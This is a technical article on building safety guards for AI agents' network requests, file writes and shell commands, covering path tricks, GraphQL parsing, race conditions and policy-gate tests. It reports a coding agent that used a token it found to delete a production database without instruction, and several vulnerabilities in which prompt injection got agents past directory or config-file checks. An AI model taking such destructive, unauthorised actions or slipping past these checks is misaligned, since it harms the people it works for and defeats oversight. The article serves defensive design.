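A redirect is a reply that directs the client to another URL. LangChain's crawler shows why a guard has to check every redirect. The crawler had no test for private addresses until version 1.1.14. Two weeks after the first advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) reported that the crawler checked only the first URL and then followed redirects automatically, so a public page could still send it to a private machine. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026), version 1.1.18 turns off automatic redirects, checks each new location before requesting it and limits the number of redirects,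 much as step 5 describes.

Redirects are common on legitimate sites too. If the payment company moves its documentation from `docs.example.com` to `help.example.com`, the guard will escalate the redirect until the shop approves the new host. The check is worth the extra approvals because some redirects forward data. With status codes 307 and 308, the client repeats the same method and body at the new address, so if an agent posts customer details to an approved host, a redirect could send them to an unapproved one.

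A guard can't carry out step 4 if another program makes the connection. Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, had a loader that checked an address in Python and then passed the URL to a browser, which looked up the name again. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87996* notes that Playwright, the software that controlled the browser, offers no way to set the address of a connection in advance. A browser also fetches images and scripts from other hosts while loading a page, and a guard that checks only the page's URL will miss those requests.

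An outbound proxy avoids this problem. The proxy is a separate program that makes connections for the agent's programs, and a sandbox or firewall stops them from connecting any other way. The proxy applies the host rule, looks up the name, checks the addresses and connects to one of them itself. It does this for every request, including redirects and images, whether the request comes from a browser, `curl` or a script that `make` started. The shell guards in the earlier sections couldn't inspect that script, but the proxy can check the script's requests without reading it.

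For an `https` request, a client normally gives the proxy only the host and port and encrypts everything else. If an agent contacts its hosting provider, the proxy can see the destination but not whether the request reads a log or deletes a disk. To read the request, the proxy has to decrypt it, which requires the agent's programs to accept a certificate from the proxy. Some programs reject the certificate, and decryption also exposes every password and access token in the traffic to the proxy. The guard could instead inspect the request before encryption, but only if the agent sends it through a tool that the developer controls.

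### What the method promises

Every HTTP request has a method, such as `GET` or `POST`. RFC 9110, the current standard for HTTP, defines a method as safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. `GET`, `HEAD`, `OPTIONS` and `TRACE` are safe, while `POST`, `PUT`, `PATCH` and `DELETE` are not.

This definition covers what the client asks for, and a server may still do something else. Some web software puts an action in the query, as in `page?do=delete`. RFC 9110 requires the site's owner to refuse such an action when it arrives with a safe method, but not every owner does. An agent checking a website for broken links might delete something by following a "delete" link on an old administration page, even if it uses only `GET`.

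A guard that allows `GET` and escalates everything else is a sensible starting point for services that follow the HTTP standard. As with PostgreSQL's function labels, the rule's accuracy depends on whoever wrote the code, in this case the server. Even a `GET` that changes nothing on the server can carry private data in its URL, so the guard needs the rule about hosts as well.

The guard also has to determine which HTTP method a request uses. `curl` sends a `GET` request by default, but its `-d` option, which adds a body, changes the method to `POST` even if the command doesn't contain that word. A rule that searches for `-X POST` will miss such a request. As with `sort` and its output option, the guard needs a description of the program's options.

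### One address for reading and deleting

Many services give each kind of object its own path, so that `GET /volumes/v1` reads a storage volume and `DELETE /volumes/v1` removes it. The method and path are then enough to identify the operation. GraphQL, a query language for web services, works differently. The client writes a query for exactly the data it wants and usually sends it with `POST` to one address that handles everything. With a made-up hosting company, a read and a deletion could look like this:

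```
POST https://api.host.example/graphql
{"query": "query { volume(id: \"v1\") { name deletedAt } }"}

POST https://api.host.example/graphql
{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"v1\") }"}
```

The requests to read data and to delete the volume have the same scheme, host, port, path and method. A guard that escalates every `POST` interrupts the agent at every read, but one that allows `POST` to this address also lets the agent delete the volume.

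Suppose the policy is that any deletion needs a person's approval. The table shows what different rules do with the two requests.

| Rule | Read | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Allow this host | Allow | False allow |
| Escalate the method `DELETE` | Allow | False allow |
| Escalate every method except the safe ones | False alarm | Ask |
| Escalate any body that contains "delete" | False alarm, because of `deletedAt` | Ask |
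| Escalate every GraphQL mutation | Allow | Ask |
| Escalate mutations named on a list of deletions | Allow | Ask |

A GraphQL operation is a query, a mutation or a subscription (which delivers updates as they happen). The GraphQL specification permits side effects only in the top-level fields of a mutation, such as `volumeDelete` above. A guard can therefore parse the body to determine whether the agent is asking to change anything, if the server's developers followed the specification.

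The guard needs two parsers for the body, because the GraphQL text is inside a JSON string. JSON can represent a letter directly or as a numeric code, so the guard has to decode the JSON before it checks the operation. It should refuse a body that contains the `query` key twice, since JSON parsers differ on which copy they keep. GraphQL is much easier to parse than SQL, because its grammar is small and has no competing dialects.

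One piece of GraphQL text may contain several operations, and a separate field in the JSON selects the one to run. The guard can read that field or escalate any text with more than one operation. It also has to distinguish a GraphQL field from its alias. In `mutation { cleanup: volumeDelete(volumeId: "v1") }`, `cleanup` is the name the agent chose for the result, and `volumeDelete` is the field that runs. The volume's identifier may be in a separate list of variables, so a guard that reads only the query text would miss it.

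Some clients send only a short code for a query stored on the server. To parse the query, the guard needs a copy of the server's list of stored queries. An organization that controls the server can store a few approved queries and refuse all others, much as a developer can approve certain shapes of SQL query.

For services without GraphQL, a guard can use the service's published description of its API. Many companies use the OpenAPI format, which lists each operation with its method, path and parameters. The guard matches `DELETE /volumes/v1` to a declared operation, perhaps called `deleteVolume`, which gives the shop a typed action that its policy rules can refer to by name. The guard escalates any request that matches no declared operation.

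### A deleted production database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with a GraphQL request of this kind. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS kept its data on Railway, a hosting provider. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

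Railway's own account confirms the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine and used `curl` to send a `POST` to Railway's GraphQL endpoint, with a body that called `volumeDelete` on the production volume. Nobody had told it to delete a database. Abdelwahab's explanation is that the agent treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

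A host rule would probably have allowed this request, since a developer who wants an agent to manage a website has to let it reach the hosting provider. A rule against the method `DELETE` would have allowed it too. Either a rule on the GraphQL operation or a text search for "delete" would have caught it, though the search would also raise false alarms.

The operation alone doesn't show which environment the volume belongs to. If a developer had allowed deletions in staging, the guard would have needed to look up the volume's identifier to determine that the volume was in production. Abdelwahab observes that an agent, unlike a person, may not know that "production" and "staging" are different when an API treats them alike.

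Railway could have enforced that distinction itself. It offers tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it, but this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. A narrower token works much like a limited database role. If the token in the file had been valid only for staging, the server would have refused the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning.

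Volumes deleted in Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the recovery period applied only to the dashboard.

Accounts differ on whether the backups were destroyed. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said one call had destroyed the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his complaints that the API required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere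 in case of disaster. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, which fits Abdelwahab's version better. PocketOS couldn't have known this during the outage and began rebuilding its records by hand.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. A request identical to the one that destroyed a database in April could therefore be undone in May. A guard that tries to rank operations by how much harm they do needs this information about the server, which the request does not contain.

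Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools can include a destructive one. For example, another developer's MCP server for Railway has a tool that sends the same `volumeDelete` request, according to Glama's *volume delete*. Wrapping the operation as a tool does make it easy to guard, because a rule can escalate calls to the tool by name without parsing any GraphQL.

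That rule applies only while the agent uses the tool. The agent at PocketOS had a shell and a token, so it could write the request itself. A check in Railway's command-line program has the same limit. It blocks AI agents from running a command that deletes files from a volume, but an agent that sends its own request to the API bypasses the program.

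## File paths: from a name to the file it reaches

Coding agents usually have a tool for writing files that works without the shell, and developers often limit it to one directory. The agent gives the tool a path, such as `/work/project/notes.txt`. Like a hostname, a path is a name that the operating system has to look up to find the file. If the guard and the operating system interpret the name differently, the agent can overwrite a file outside the directory.

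Suppose the policy is "write only inside `/work/project`, and ask a person about anything else". The online shop's developer has these files:

```
/work
├── project
│   ├── notes.txt
│   ├── settings.txt
│   ├── cache/
│   ├── prices.csv       (hard link, same file as /work/shared/prices.csv)
│   └── images           (symbolic link to /work/shared/images)
├── project-backup
│   └── notes.txt
└── shared
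    ├── settings.txt
    ├── prices.csv
    └── images
        └── logo.svg
```

A symbolic link is a directory entry that contains another path. If `/work/project/images` is a symbolic link to `/work/shared/images`, a program that tries to open `/work/project/images/logo.svg` opens `/work/shared/images/logo.svg`. A hard link is a second name for a file, so a change made through either name shows up under both.

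### Five versions of one rule

A guard could enforce the policy in any of the five ways below. Each version after the prefix check correctly handles the path that the previous version gets wrong.

| Version | What the guard does | Judges rightly | Misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Checks that the text starts with `/work/project` | `/work/shared/prices.csv` (ask) | `/work/project-backup/notes.txt` (false allow) |
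| Components | Splits the path at slashes and checks that the first two names are `work` and `project` | `/work/project-backup/notes.txt` (ask) | `/work/project/../shared/settings.txt` (false allow) |
| Cleaned text | Removes `..` from the text, then compares components | `/work/project/../shared/settings.txt` (ask) | `/work/project/images/logo.svg` (false allow) |
| Resolved path | Looks up every name on disk, then compares components | `/work/project/images/logo.svg` (ask) | `/work/project/cache/index.db`, if `cache` becomes a link after the check (false allow) |
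| Check on opening | Has the operating system refuse to leave the directory while it opens the file | `/work/project/cache/index.db`, in the same situation (ask) | `/work/project/prices.csv` (false allow) |

All five need a complete path. If the agent gives a relative path, such as `notes.txt`, the guard has to join it to the current directory of the tool that will write the file, which may not be the guard's own.

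An honest agent can easily trigger the fault in the prefix check. Asked to restore yesterday's notes from the backup, it might copy in the wrong direction and overwrite `/work/project-backup/notes.txt`. Ending the prefix with a slash would prevent this, as it did for URLs, but the rule would raise a false alarm at `/work//project/notes.txt`, which is the same file as `/work/project/notes.txt`.

Python's standard library has a function for each of the two comparisons. For `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib`, `commonprefix` returns `/usr/l`, which isn't a directory, while `commonpath` returns `/usr`. The documentation warns that `commonprefix` is not secure for comparing paths. Version 3.15 deprecates it, partly because developers who find it in a module about paths can easily introduce vulnerabilities with it.

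Two widely used agent tools had this flaw. The MCP filesystem server, a reference implementation, gives agents access to files in directories that the user chooses. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) reports that the server could also allow access to files outside those directories if their paths began with the same characters as an allowed directory's path. Version 2025.7.1 fixes this. In an older version numbering series, the fix is 0.6.3 according to GitLab and 0.6.4 according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025).

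Claude Code had the same fault in the check that kept it inside its working directory. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) attributes it to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". An attack needed prompt injection and another directory whose path began with the working directory's path. Such directories are common, since people name copies `project-backup` or `project-old`. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), the fault affected versions below 0.2.111. Wiz's *CVE-2025-54794* credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate, who had also reported the fault in the MCP server.

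### Two meanings of dot-dot

In a path, `..` stands for the parent directory. A guard can delete `..` and the name before it from the text, so that `src/../notes.txt` becomes `notes.txt`. Linux instead starts at the root or the current directory and looks up one component at a time, according to *path_resolution(7)* in the Linux man-pages. When it meets a symbolic link to a directory, it continues from that directory, so a `..` right after the link means the parent of the directory the link leads to.

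The two methods can therefore reach different files. The table follows both through `/work/project/images/../settings.txt`.

| Component | After cleaning the text | Where Linux is |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/project` | `/work/project` | `/work/project` |
| `images` | `/work/project/images` | `/work/shared/images` |
| `..` | `/work/project` | `/work/shared` |
| `settings.txt` | `/work/project/settings.txt` | `/work/shared/settings.txt` |

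A guard that cleans the path as text treats the write as a change to the settings of the agent's own project. If it then passes on the original path, the writing tool overwrites the settings that every project shares. Passing on the cleaned path would avoid that, but the agent might then change a different file from the one it intended.

Programmers have argued for decades about which meaning of `..` is right. Pike (2000), in *Lexical File Names in Plan 9 or Getting Dot-Dot Right*, describes a Unix system on which `/home/ken` and `/home/rob` were links to different disks. From `/home/ken`, the command `cd ../rob` failed because `..` led to a directory on Ken's disk with no `rob` in it. Pike considered this baffling for users and defined `..` in Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, as removing the last name from the path. Tobin (1989), in *Symlinks and ..*, had already made the opposing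 case that a directory should be the same however you got there. He added that people sometimes want one behaviour and sometimes the other.

Unix shells offer both. Bash remembers the path the user typed and applies the textual meaning to `cd`, while the programs it starts get the operating system's meaning:

```
cd /work/project/images
cat ../settings.txt       # prints /work/shared/settings.txt
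cd ..
cat settings.txt          # prints /work/project/settings.txt
```

An agent that reads `../settings.txt`, changes to the parent directory and then edits `settings.txt` has edited a file it never read.

Windows generally resolves `..` using only the text of the path. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) notes that Windows opens `b` when given `a/../b`, even if `a` doesn't exist, whereas Unix looks up `a` and follows any link there. A guard that resolves `..` from the text alone may therefore identify the correct file on a developer's Windows laptop but the wrong one on the Linux server that runs the same code.

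The names of library functions make the choice easy to get wrong. On most systems, Python's `abspath` only joins the path to the current directory and cleans the text with `normpath`, whose documentation warns that this can change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links. Python's `resolve()` looks up the links on disk, but in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, `path.resolve()` only works on the text, and a developer has to call `realpath` to follow links.

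### Following the links

The MCP filesystem server also had a fault of this kind. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) reports that symbolic links inside the allowed directories could give access to files elsewhere, until the developers fixed it in the same release as the prefix fault. Such links are often legitimate. For example, the shop's developer made `images` so that several projects could share one set of pictures. But an agent asked to shrink one project's pictures would shrink them for all of those projects.

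Resolving the path catches this, but the guard has to resolve the directory it checks against as well as the agent's path. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a guard that resolves only the agent's path will treat every file in `/tmp/project` as outside that directory.

The guard may also have to check a path to a file that doesn't exist yet. It can resolve the parent directory and then add the new name, but that name may already belong to a link whose target is missing. Python's `exists` returns `False` for such a broken link, so a guard that relies on it would treat the write as creating a new file in the project. An ordinary write, however, follows the link and creates the file at the link's target, which may be outside the project. The guard should therefore check whether the last part of the path is a link, using a call that doesn't follow links, such as `lstat`.

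Whether a guard should follow a link at the end of a path also depends on the operation. Writing to a link changes the file it leads to, but `rm /work/project/images` removes only the link, which is in the project. A guard that resolved the whole path would raise a false alarm for that command, though it would be right to stop `rm -r /work/project/images/*`, which deletes the shared pictures.

### Several names for one file

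Resolving links and removing `..` still doesn't guarantee one spelling per file, because filesystems differ in which names they treat as equal.

| Two names | Same file on |
|---|---|
| `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` | Windows and most Macs |
| `café.txt` with é as one character, and with e followed by a separate accent | Macs |
| `src\app.py` and `src/app.py` | Windows |
| `C:\Program Files` and `C:\PROGRA~1` | Windows, if it has created short names |
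| `notes.txt` and `notes.txt.` | Windows, for most programs |
| Two hard links to a file | All three systems |

The name "café" can be stored as two different sequences of numbers that look identical on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns those numbers, defines normalisation as converting such equivalents to a single form. Most Linux filesystems don't normalise names, so a file with each spelling can exist side by side. An agent that copies a filename from the end of a sentence could also include the full stop.

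On a Mac, a case-sensitive rule that permits writes inside `/work/project` raises a false alarm when the agent writes to `/Work/Project/notes.txt`. A case-sensitive rule that forbids writes to a protected file does more harm, because the agent can get past it by capitalizing the file's name differently. Converting every path to lower case would help on a Mac but could cause false allows on Linux, where `/work/Project` may be a different directory that the agent has no permission to change.

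Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, stops the agent from changing some configuration files, including `.cursor/mcp.json`. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) reports that versions up to 1.6.23 compared the file names case-sensitively. On a filesystem that ignores case, prompt injection could make the agent change these files and then run an attacker's code. According to Lakera, an AI security company, the fault affected Windows and macOS, and version 1.7 normalises paths and ignores case in the comparison. Lakera concludes that such checks need to understand "intent, not just syntax", but the fix suggests a more modest lesson, since it only corrected how names were compared.

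A month after that disclosure, GCVE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) recorded another fault in the same protection and attributed it to quirks in how NTFS, the usual Windows filesystem, handles paths. Ignoring case evidently didn't cover all the ways of writing a name on Windows. Some Windows names also refer to devices instead of files. If an agent saves a report as `NUL`, the report is lost, because that device discards everything it receives. Neil recommends checking paths that an attacker might control with Go's `IsLocal` function, which rejects these device names, absolute paths, and paths that leave the directory through `..`.

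A guard can avoid much of this by comparing files instead of names. Unix systems identify a file by a filesystem number and an inode number within that filesystem, and Windows has an equivalent. If the file the agent wants to write has the same pair of numbers as a protected file, it is the same file, however the agent spelled the path. The comparison also catches hard links. But it can't protect a file that doesn't exist yet, and creating a new configuration file can do as much harm as changing an old one. For new files, the guard still has to compare names by the filesystem's rules.

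Hard links remain awkward for a rule about directories. Both names of `prices.csv` refer directly to the same file, so resolving `/work/project/prices.csv` returns that path unchanged. The file's link count shows that it has two names but not where the other one is. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, can use hard links to share one copy of a package's files between projects. An agent that edits one of those files in place to track down a bug may change the package in every project on the machine that shares the file.

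### Between the check and the write

Even a correct resolution is only correct at the time of the check. Suppose a build script is running alongside the agent:

1. The agent asks to write `/work/project/cache/index.db`. The guard resolves the path, finds it inside the project and allows the write.
2. The build script moves `cache` to `/work/shared/cache`, so that other projects can use it, and puts a symbolic link in its place.
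3. The writing tool opens the path that the guard checked, follows the new link and overwrites the shared index.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, or TOCTOU. An attacker with access to the directory can try to trigger it on purpose. It should rarely happen by accident when the write follows the check within a millisecond. Escalation makes it more likely, because the gap then lasts until somebody answers the prompt, and the path may lead to a different file by the time they approve it.

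Checking the path again just before the write shortens the time in which it can change but doesn't eliminate it. Neil shows the problem in a short Go program that resolves the links, confirms that the result is a local path and then opens it. Opening the path looks it up a second time, and the directories may have changed since the check.

The remedy is to look up the path only once. The guard opens `/work/project` and receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the directory itself rather than its name. The tool then calls the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open the agent's path starting from that directory and to fail if the path leads outside it. Older systems have a call, `openat`, that starts from a descriptor, but it accepts absolute paths and follows `..` and links even when they lead outside the directory.

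Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which lets a program restrict the lookup. With the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag, according to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, opening fails if any component of the path is not beneath the starting directory. The kernel returns `EXDEV` if it detects an escape, or `EAGAIN` if another process was moving directories and it can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside. After `EAGAIN`, the program may try again. A successful call returns a descriptor for the opened file, so later changes to the path don't affect where the text goes.

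In outline, a writing tool could use it like this:

```
root = open("/work/project")         # once, before the agent starts

write(path, text):                   # path is relative to /work/project
    file = openat2(root, path,
                   for writing, create if missing,
                   RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
    if the error is EAGAIN:
        try again, up to three times
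    if opening failed:
        return ASK
    if file is not an ordinary file, or has more than one name:
        return ASK
    empty the file and write text to it
```

Magic links are special entries, mostly in the `/proc` directory, that can lead outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but that may change, so the manual advises programs to also set the separate flag for magic links. The test for more than one name catches `prices.csv`, but it also raises a false alarm whenever the agent edits a hard-linked file that is meant to be shared. The tool empties the file only after this test, because having Linux empty it on opening would destroy the price list before anyone had been asked.

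The descriptor doesn't help if the agent can replace `/work/project` before the guard opens it, because the guard will then start from the wrong directory. The documentation for pathrs, a library for opening files safely, strongly warns against opening the starting directory inside a tree that an attacker may control.

### What `openat2` and `os.Root` cover

Go 1.24 introduced `os.Root`, which gives programs a similar restriction on most operating systems. A developer opens a directory as a root and uses the root's own functions to work with files. The table compares it with `openat2` on Linux.

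| | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `os.Root` |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the path | In the kernel | In Go's library, one component at a time |
| A `..` or relative link that leads outside | Fails | Fails |
| An absolute link, even to somewhere inside | Fails | Fails |
| Symbolic links in one path | Up to 40 | Up to 8 |
| Another disk or directory mounted inside | Follows it, unless the program adds `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Follows it |
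| Hard links | Doesn't detect them | Doesn't detect them |
| Operations | Opens and creates files | Also deletes, renames and makes directories |

Both reject absolute links, even when the target is inside the project. If the developer links `latest` to `/work/project/releases/v7`, neither will open a file through that link, though a relative link to `releases/v7` works. Linux also offers `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, which resolves an absolute link as if the starting directory were the top of the filesystem. That suits a container, but here Linux would look for `/work/project/work/project/releases/v7`.

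Development containers often mount a directory from the host machine inside the project, so an agent writing there changes the host's files. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` prevents this, but the manual recommends making it optional because many users rely on such mounts. `os.Root` doesn't block them. Neil explains that it is meant to stop tricks available to ordinary users, and that creating such a mount takes administrator rights. According to its documentation, `os.Root` also doesn't block access to device files or the special files in `/proc`.

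`os.Root` can create a symbolic link that points outside the directory, because it doesn't check the link's target. It won't follow that link later, but a backup script or a shell command will. A guard should therefore check both the link's own path and its target before allowing an agent to create the link.

Go's developers have repaired `os.Root` several times. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes a race in the function that changes a file's permissions. The function checked its target first, then relied on an option that the Linux system call silently ignored. If another process swapped the target for a link after the check, the function could change the permissions of a file outside the root. In another race, listing a directory could reveal the size and modification time of files outside the root, though Go's *os* notes that the flaw didn't allow reading or writing them. Go's *Vulnerability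 Report* (2026), from July, describes a fault that didn't require a race. For one form of path on Unix, `os.Root` followed a final symbolic link out of the directory. Versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fix this.

The July fault is a parser differential inside the protective library. Go's code repeats the kernel's walk through the path, so it has to treat every unusual form as the kernel does. `openat2` removes that source of error by leaving the walk to the kernel. Neil says Go plans to use it where possible, to improve speed. Kernel code can have bugs too. FreeBSD's earlier version of the same restriction had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with a version modelled on Linux.

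Both methods also work only if the program that opens the file uses them. A developer can build them into an agent's file-writing tool, and ShellPlan could apply them to redirections because it opens those files itself. But `sort -o` opens its output file by name, as do `git`, `make` and scripts. A guard can't ensure that these programs use a descriptor it gives them, but a sandbox can limit them all.

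### The right file with the wrong contents

Suppose all of this works, and the agent can change only ordinary files inside `/work/project`. One of them is the Makefile, which defines where the build puts its output and how to delete it:

```
OUT = build

clean:
	rm -rf $(OUT)/*
```

The agent renames the variable to `BUILD_DIR` because the old name was unclear, but it misses the last line, which still uses the old name. The change looks like routine tidying, and the rule about where the agent may write allows it because the path is correct and there are no links. Make replaces an undefined variable with nothing, so the next `make clean` runs `rm -rf /*` and, as with an empty shell variable, deletes the user's own files, far outside the directory where the agent may write.

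Changing a configuration file can also cause code to run. Cursor's `mcp.json`, for example, lists a project's MCP servers, including the commands that start them. Git runs scripts called hooks from the repository's directory when somebody commits or merges. These files are often inside the project, so a guard that checks only whether a file is in the project directory will allow changes to them.

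A developer can place known files of this kind in a stricter zone, where every write needs approval. The list is hard to complete, because a test runner or a package manager may have its own configuration files that start programs. Edits to ordinary source code can also lead to execution. If the agent edits `app.py` and then runs the tests, the tests execute the code it wrote. But a guard that asked about every source file would leave the agent little it could do without approval. The resolved path identifies which file will change, so the guard can show a person the difference between the old and new contents. In the Makefile, that difference would show the new variable name but perhaps not the forgotten line several screens below.

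## Rules on typed actions instead of text

With a separate guard for each interpreter, the online shop has to write its policy on deletions separately for SQL, shell commands, HTTP requests and file paths. If a guard first translates every payload into a typed action, the shop can write the policy once. The translation still requires all the parsing and lookups, and if it sets a field to the wrong value, every rule that uses that field can give the wrong result.

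### One deletion rule for four payloads

A parse tree describes a payload in the terms of the payload's language. A deletion is a `DeleteStmt` node in a PostgreSQL tree, but a command named `rm` or an option of `find` in a shell tree. Typed actions describe all these deletions with the same vocabulary. The shop's policy needs a verb, a target, an actor (who is acting) and a scope (which records the action affects and how many).

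Suppose the shop keeps session records in its database, copies each one to a JSON file and also manages them through a web service. Its agent may delete up to 2,000 expired session records at a time, and a person must approve any other deletion:

```
judge(action):                                  # for every deletion
    if any field is UNKNOWN:                    return ASK
    if action.actor is not "clean-up agent":    return ASK
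    if action.target is not "session records":  return ASK
    if action.scope.which is not "expired":     return ASK
    if action.scope.count > 2000:               return ASK
    return ALLOW
```

The agent could delete expired records with any of these payloads:

```
DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires_at < now()
find /work/project/sessions -name '*.json' -mtime +30 -delete
DELETE https://api.shop.example/sessions?expired=true
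delete_file(path="/work/project/sessions/1041.json")
```

| Payload | Which records | How many | Verdict | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Expired, from the condition in the tree | 1,200, from a count beforehand | Allow | The shopping carts that a cascade also deletes |
| Command | Unknown | Known, from the same `find` without `-delete` | Ask | Whether an old file means an expired session |
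| Request | Expired, if the service's description defines the parameter that way | Unknown | Ask | Everything the server does with the request |
| File operation | Expired, once the guard has read the file | 1 | Allow | How many other files the agent has deleted |

The command tests when each file last changed, and a session that lasts 90 days may still be valid after 30 days without a change. A more lenient translator might record `-mtime +30` as "expired", and the rule would then let the agent delete valid sessions.

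The server determines how many records a request deletes. Some servers ignore parameters they don't recognise, so a request with the misspelling `expire=true` could delete every session. The guard can catch the misspelling by checking the parameter's name against the service's description.

None of the payloads contains the actor. The database identifies an account, the operating system a user and the web service a token, but all three may belong to the developer, so the software around the agent has to fill in the actor field.

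Someone also has to define which operations each verb, such as "delete", covers. Emptying a file with `>` destroys its contents but leaves the file in place, and `UPDATE sessions SET deleted = true` marks rows as deleted without removing them. If the translator records both as "write", the deletion rule never applies to them.

### How Jing's gate translates a command

The policy gate that Jing tested on Linux decides from records like these. Its translator, called the realiser, turns a command string into a record with these fields:

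- a status, which shows whether the realiser could read the command
- the verb and its operands
- the number of targets that wildcards or variables added
- each target path, with the zone it belongs to after the realiser has followed any links
- any variables set in front of the program's name
- a hash of the program file, if the command gives the program by its path

Zones are areas of the filesystem with different rules, such as the agent's working area, a protected area and everything outside.

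The realiser marks pipelines, subshells, command substitutions and groups in braces as undecidable because it can't list their commands in advance. This includes the harmless `grep` and `sort` pipeline that ShellPlan compiles into its typed plan. The realiser splits commands joined by semicolons or line breaks, and the gate checks each part. If the gate denies any part, the whole payload is denied. A payload that acts on more than one object goes to review.

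The gate applies seven rules to each record:

1. Fail closed if the realiser could not read the command or the gate itself hits an error.
2. Treat certain verbs as sensitive, but less so if their effect in this case is mild.
3. Check the program's identity by its name, its position in the command and the contents of its file.
4. Judge each target by the zone it resolves to.
5. Protect the top directory of the workspace itself.
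6. Take into account how many targets there are and how many of them came from expansion.
7. If the agent has declared which objects it will act on, check that the declaration covers all of them.

When the gate approves an action, it issues a single-use credential. The credential is tied to the verb, the full argument list, the content and the identity of each file, so it does not work if another file replaces the approved one.

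An agent can also skip the realiser and submit a record directly. While testing both routes, Jing found that the two programs producing the records used one field for different roles. The gate therefore gave opposite verdicts on the same request, depending on the route. The fault resembles a parser differential, except that both programs had filled in the field with a value of the correct type.

### What the gate got right and what it missed

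Jing set 61 test cases in advance, and the gate judged all of them correctly, with and without declarations from the agent. Jing wrote both the cases and the rules, so they may share blind spots. To find some of these, Jing introduced 50 deliberate faults into the gate, one at a time, and the tests detected 46. No case failed when `su`, a command for switching users, was missing from the list of privileged tools, and no case included a declared path that passed through a symbolic link.

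Detection of one fault depended on which files existed at the time. Deleting a test file raised the score from 46 to 47, because a wildcard then expanded differently.

The gate did worse on 216 commands carried over from an earlier Windows benchmark. It allowed 30 that the benchmark marks for denial. Jing attributes 20 of these to problems with the test material, such as attacks in scripts that the converted test left out. The other 10 reflect a gap in the gate, which checks only zones. The Windows rules protected some directories by name, including the version-control directories that hold Git's hooks.

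Jing also ran 65 payloads with and without the gate. A payload "escaped" if it should have been denied and its forbidden effect occurred.

| | No gate | Gate stops denials | Gate stops denials and "ask" verdicts | AppArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Harmless payloads blocked (of 8) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Jing set up AppArmor, a Linux sandbox, with the same policy. Some of AppArmor's escapes happened because it can't allow writing in an area without also allowing that area to be destroyed.

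The gate returned "ask" for all eight harmless payloads because it did not recognise the comments and other standard lines around the commands. It blocked none of them, but only because "ask" verdicts did not stop anything. Once Jing removed those lines, the gate could treat "ask" as a block and still let all eight through. With only eight payloads, though, the true false-alarm rate could be around a third.

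Two faults that Jing found show how an incomplete record can lead to a false allow. In an early version, a command with a syntax error produced an empty list of arguments, so the gate found no target to check and allowed the command. Later, after Jing relaxed the rule that escalates every action without a path, the gate allowed a recursive deletion whose path had a trailing space inside its quotation marks. The realiser treats any word containing a space as text, so it had recorded no target. Jing added a check for such cases. The shop's `rm -r "old logs"` would presumably have caused the same fault.

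Jing lists further limits. The gate carries no state from one statement to the next, so if an agent changes the directories the shell searches for programs, that change doesn't affect how the gate evaluates the next command. The gate can identify what a name refers to only if the command gives a path. Its records describe only the filesystem, so they don't cover what a network request does. The results come from a single-author preprint and haven't been independently checked.

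### Designs that start from tool calls

Many tools don't need a realiser. When a model calls `send_email(to, body)`, the call is already a record with a name and typed fields.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard whose rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, written as fixed values, wildcards or regular expressions. The guard blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes to them as the agent learns more.

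In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice's email asks the agent to post a summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes allowing the tools for that. Once the agent knows the recipient's name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that person. Another email contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. If these mislead the model, it will propose a rule that allows sending email.

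Progent compares every proposed policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, while one that adds permissions needs approval. For the protection to hold, a change that does both must also require approval.

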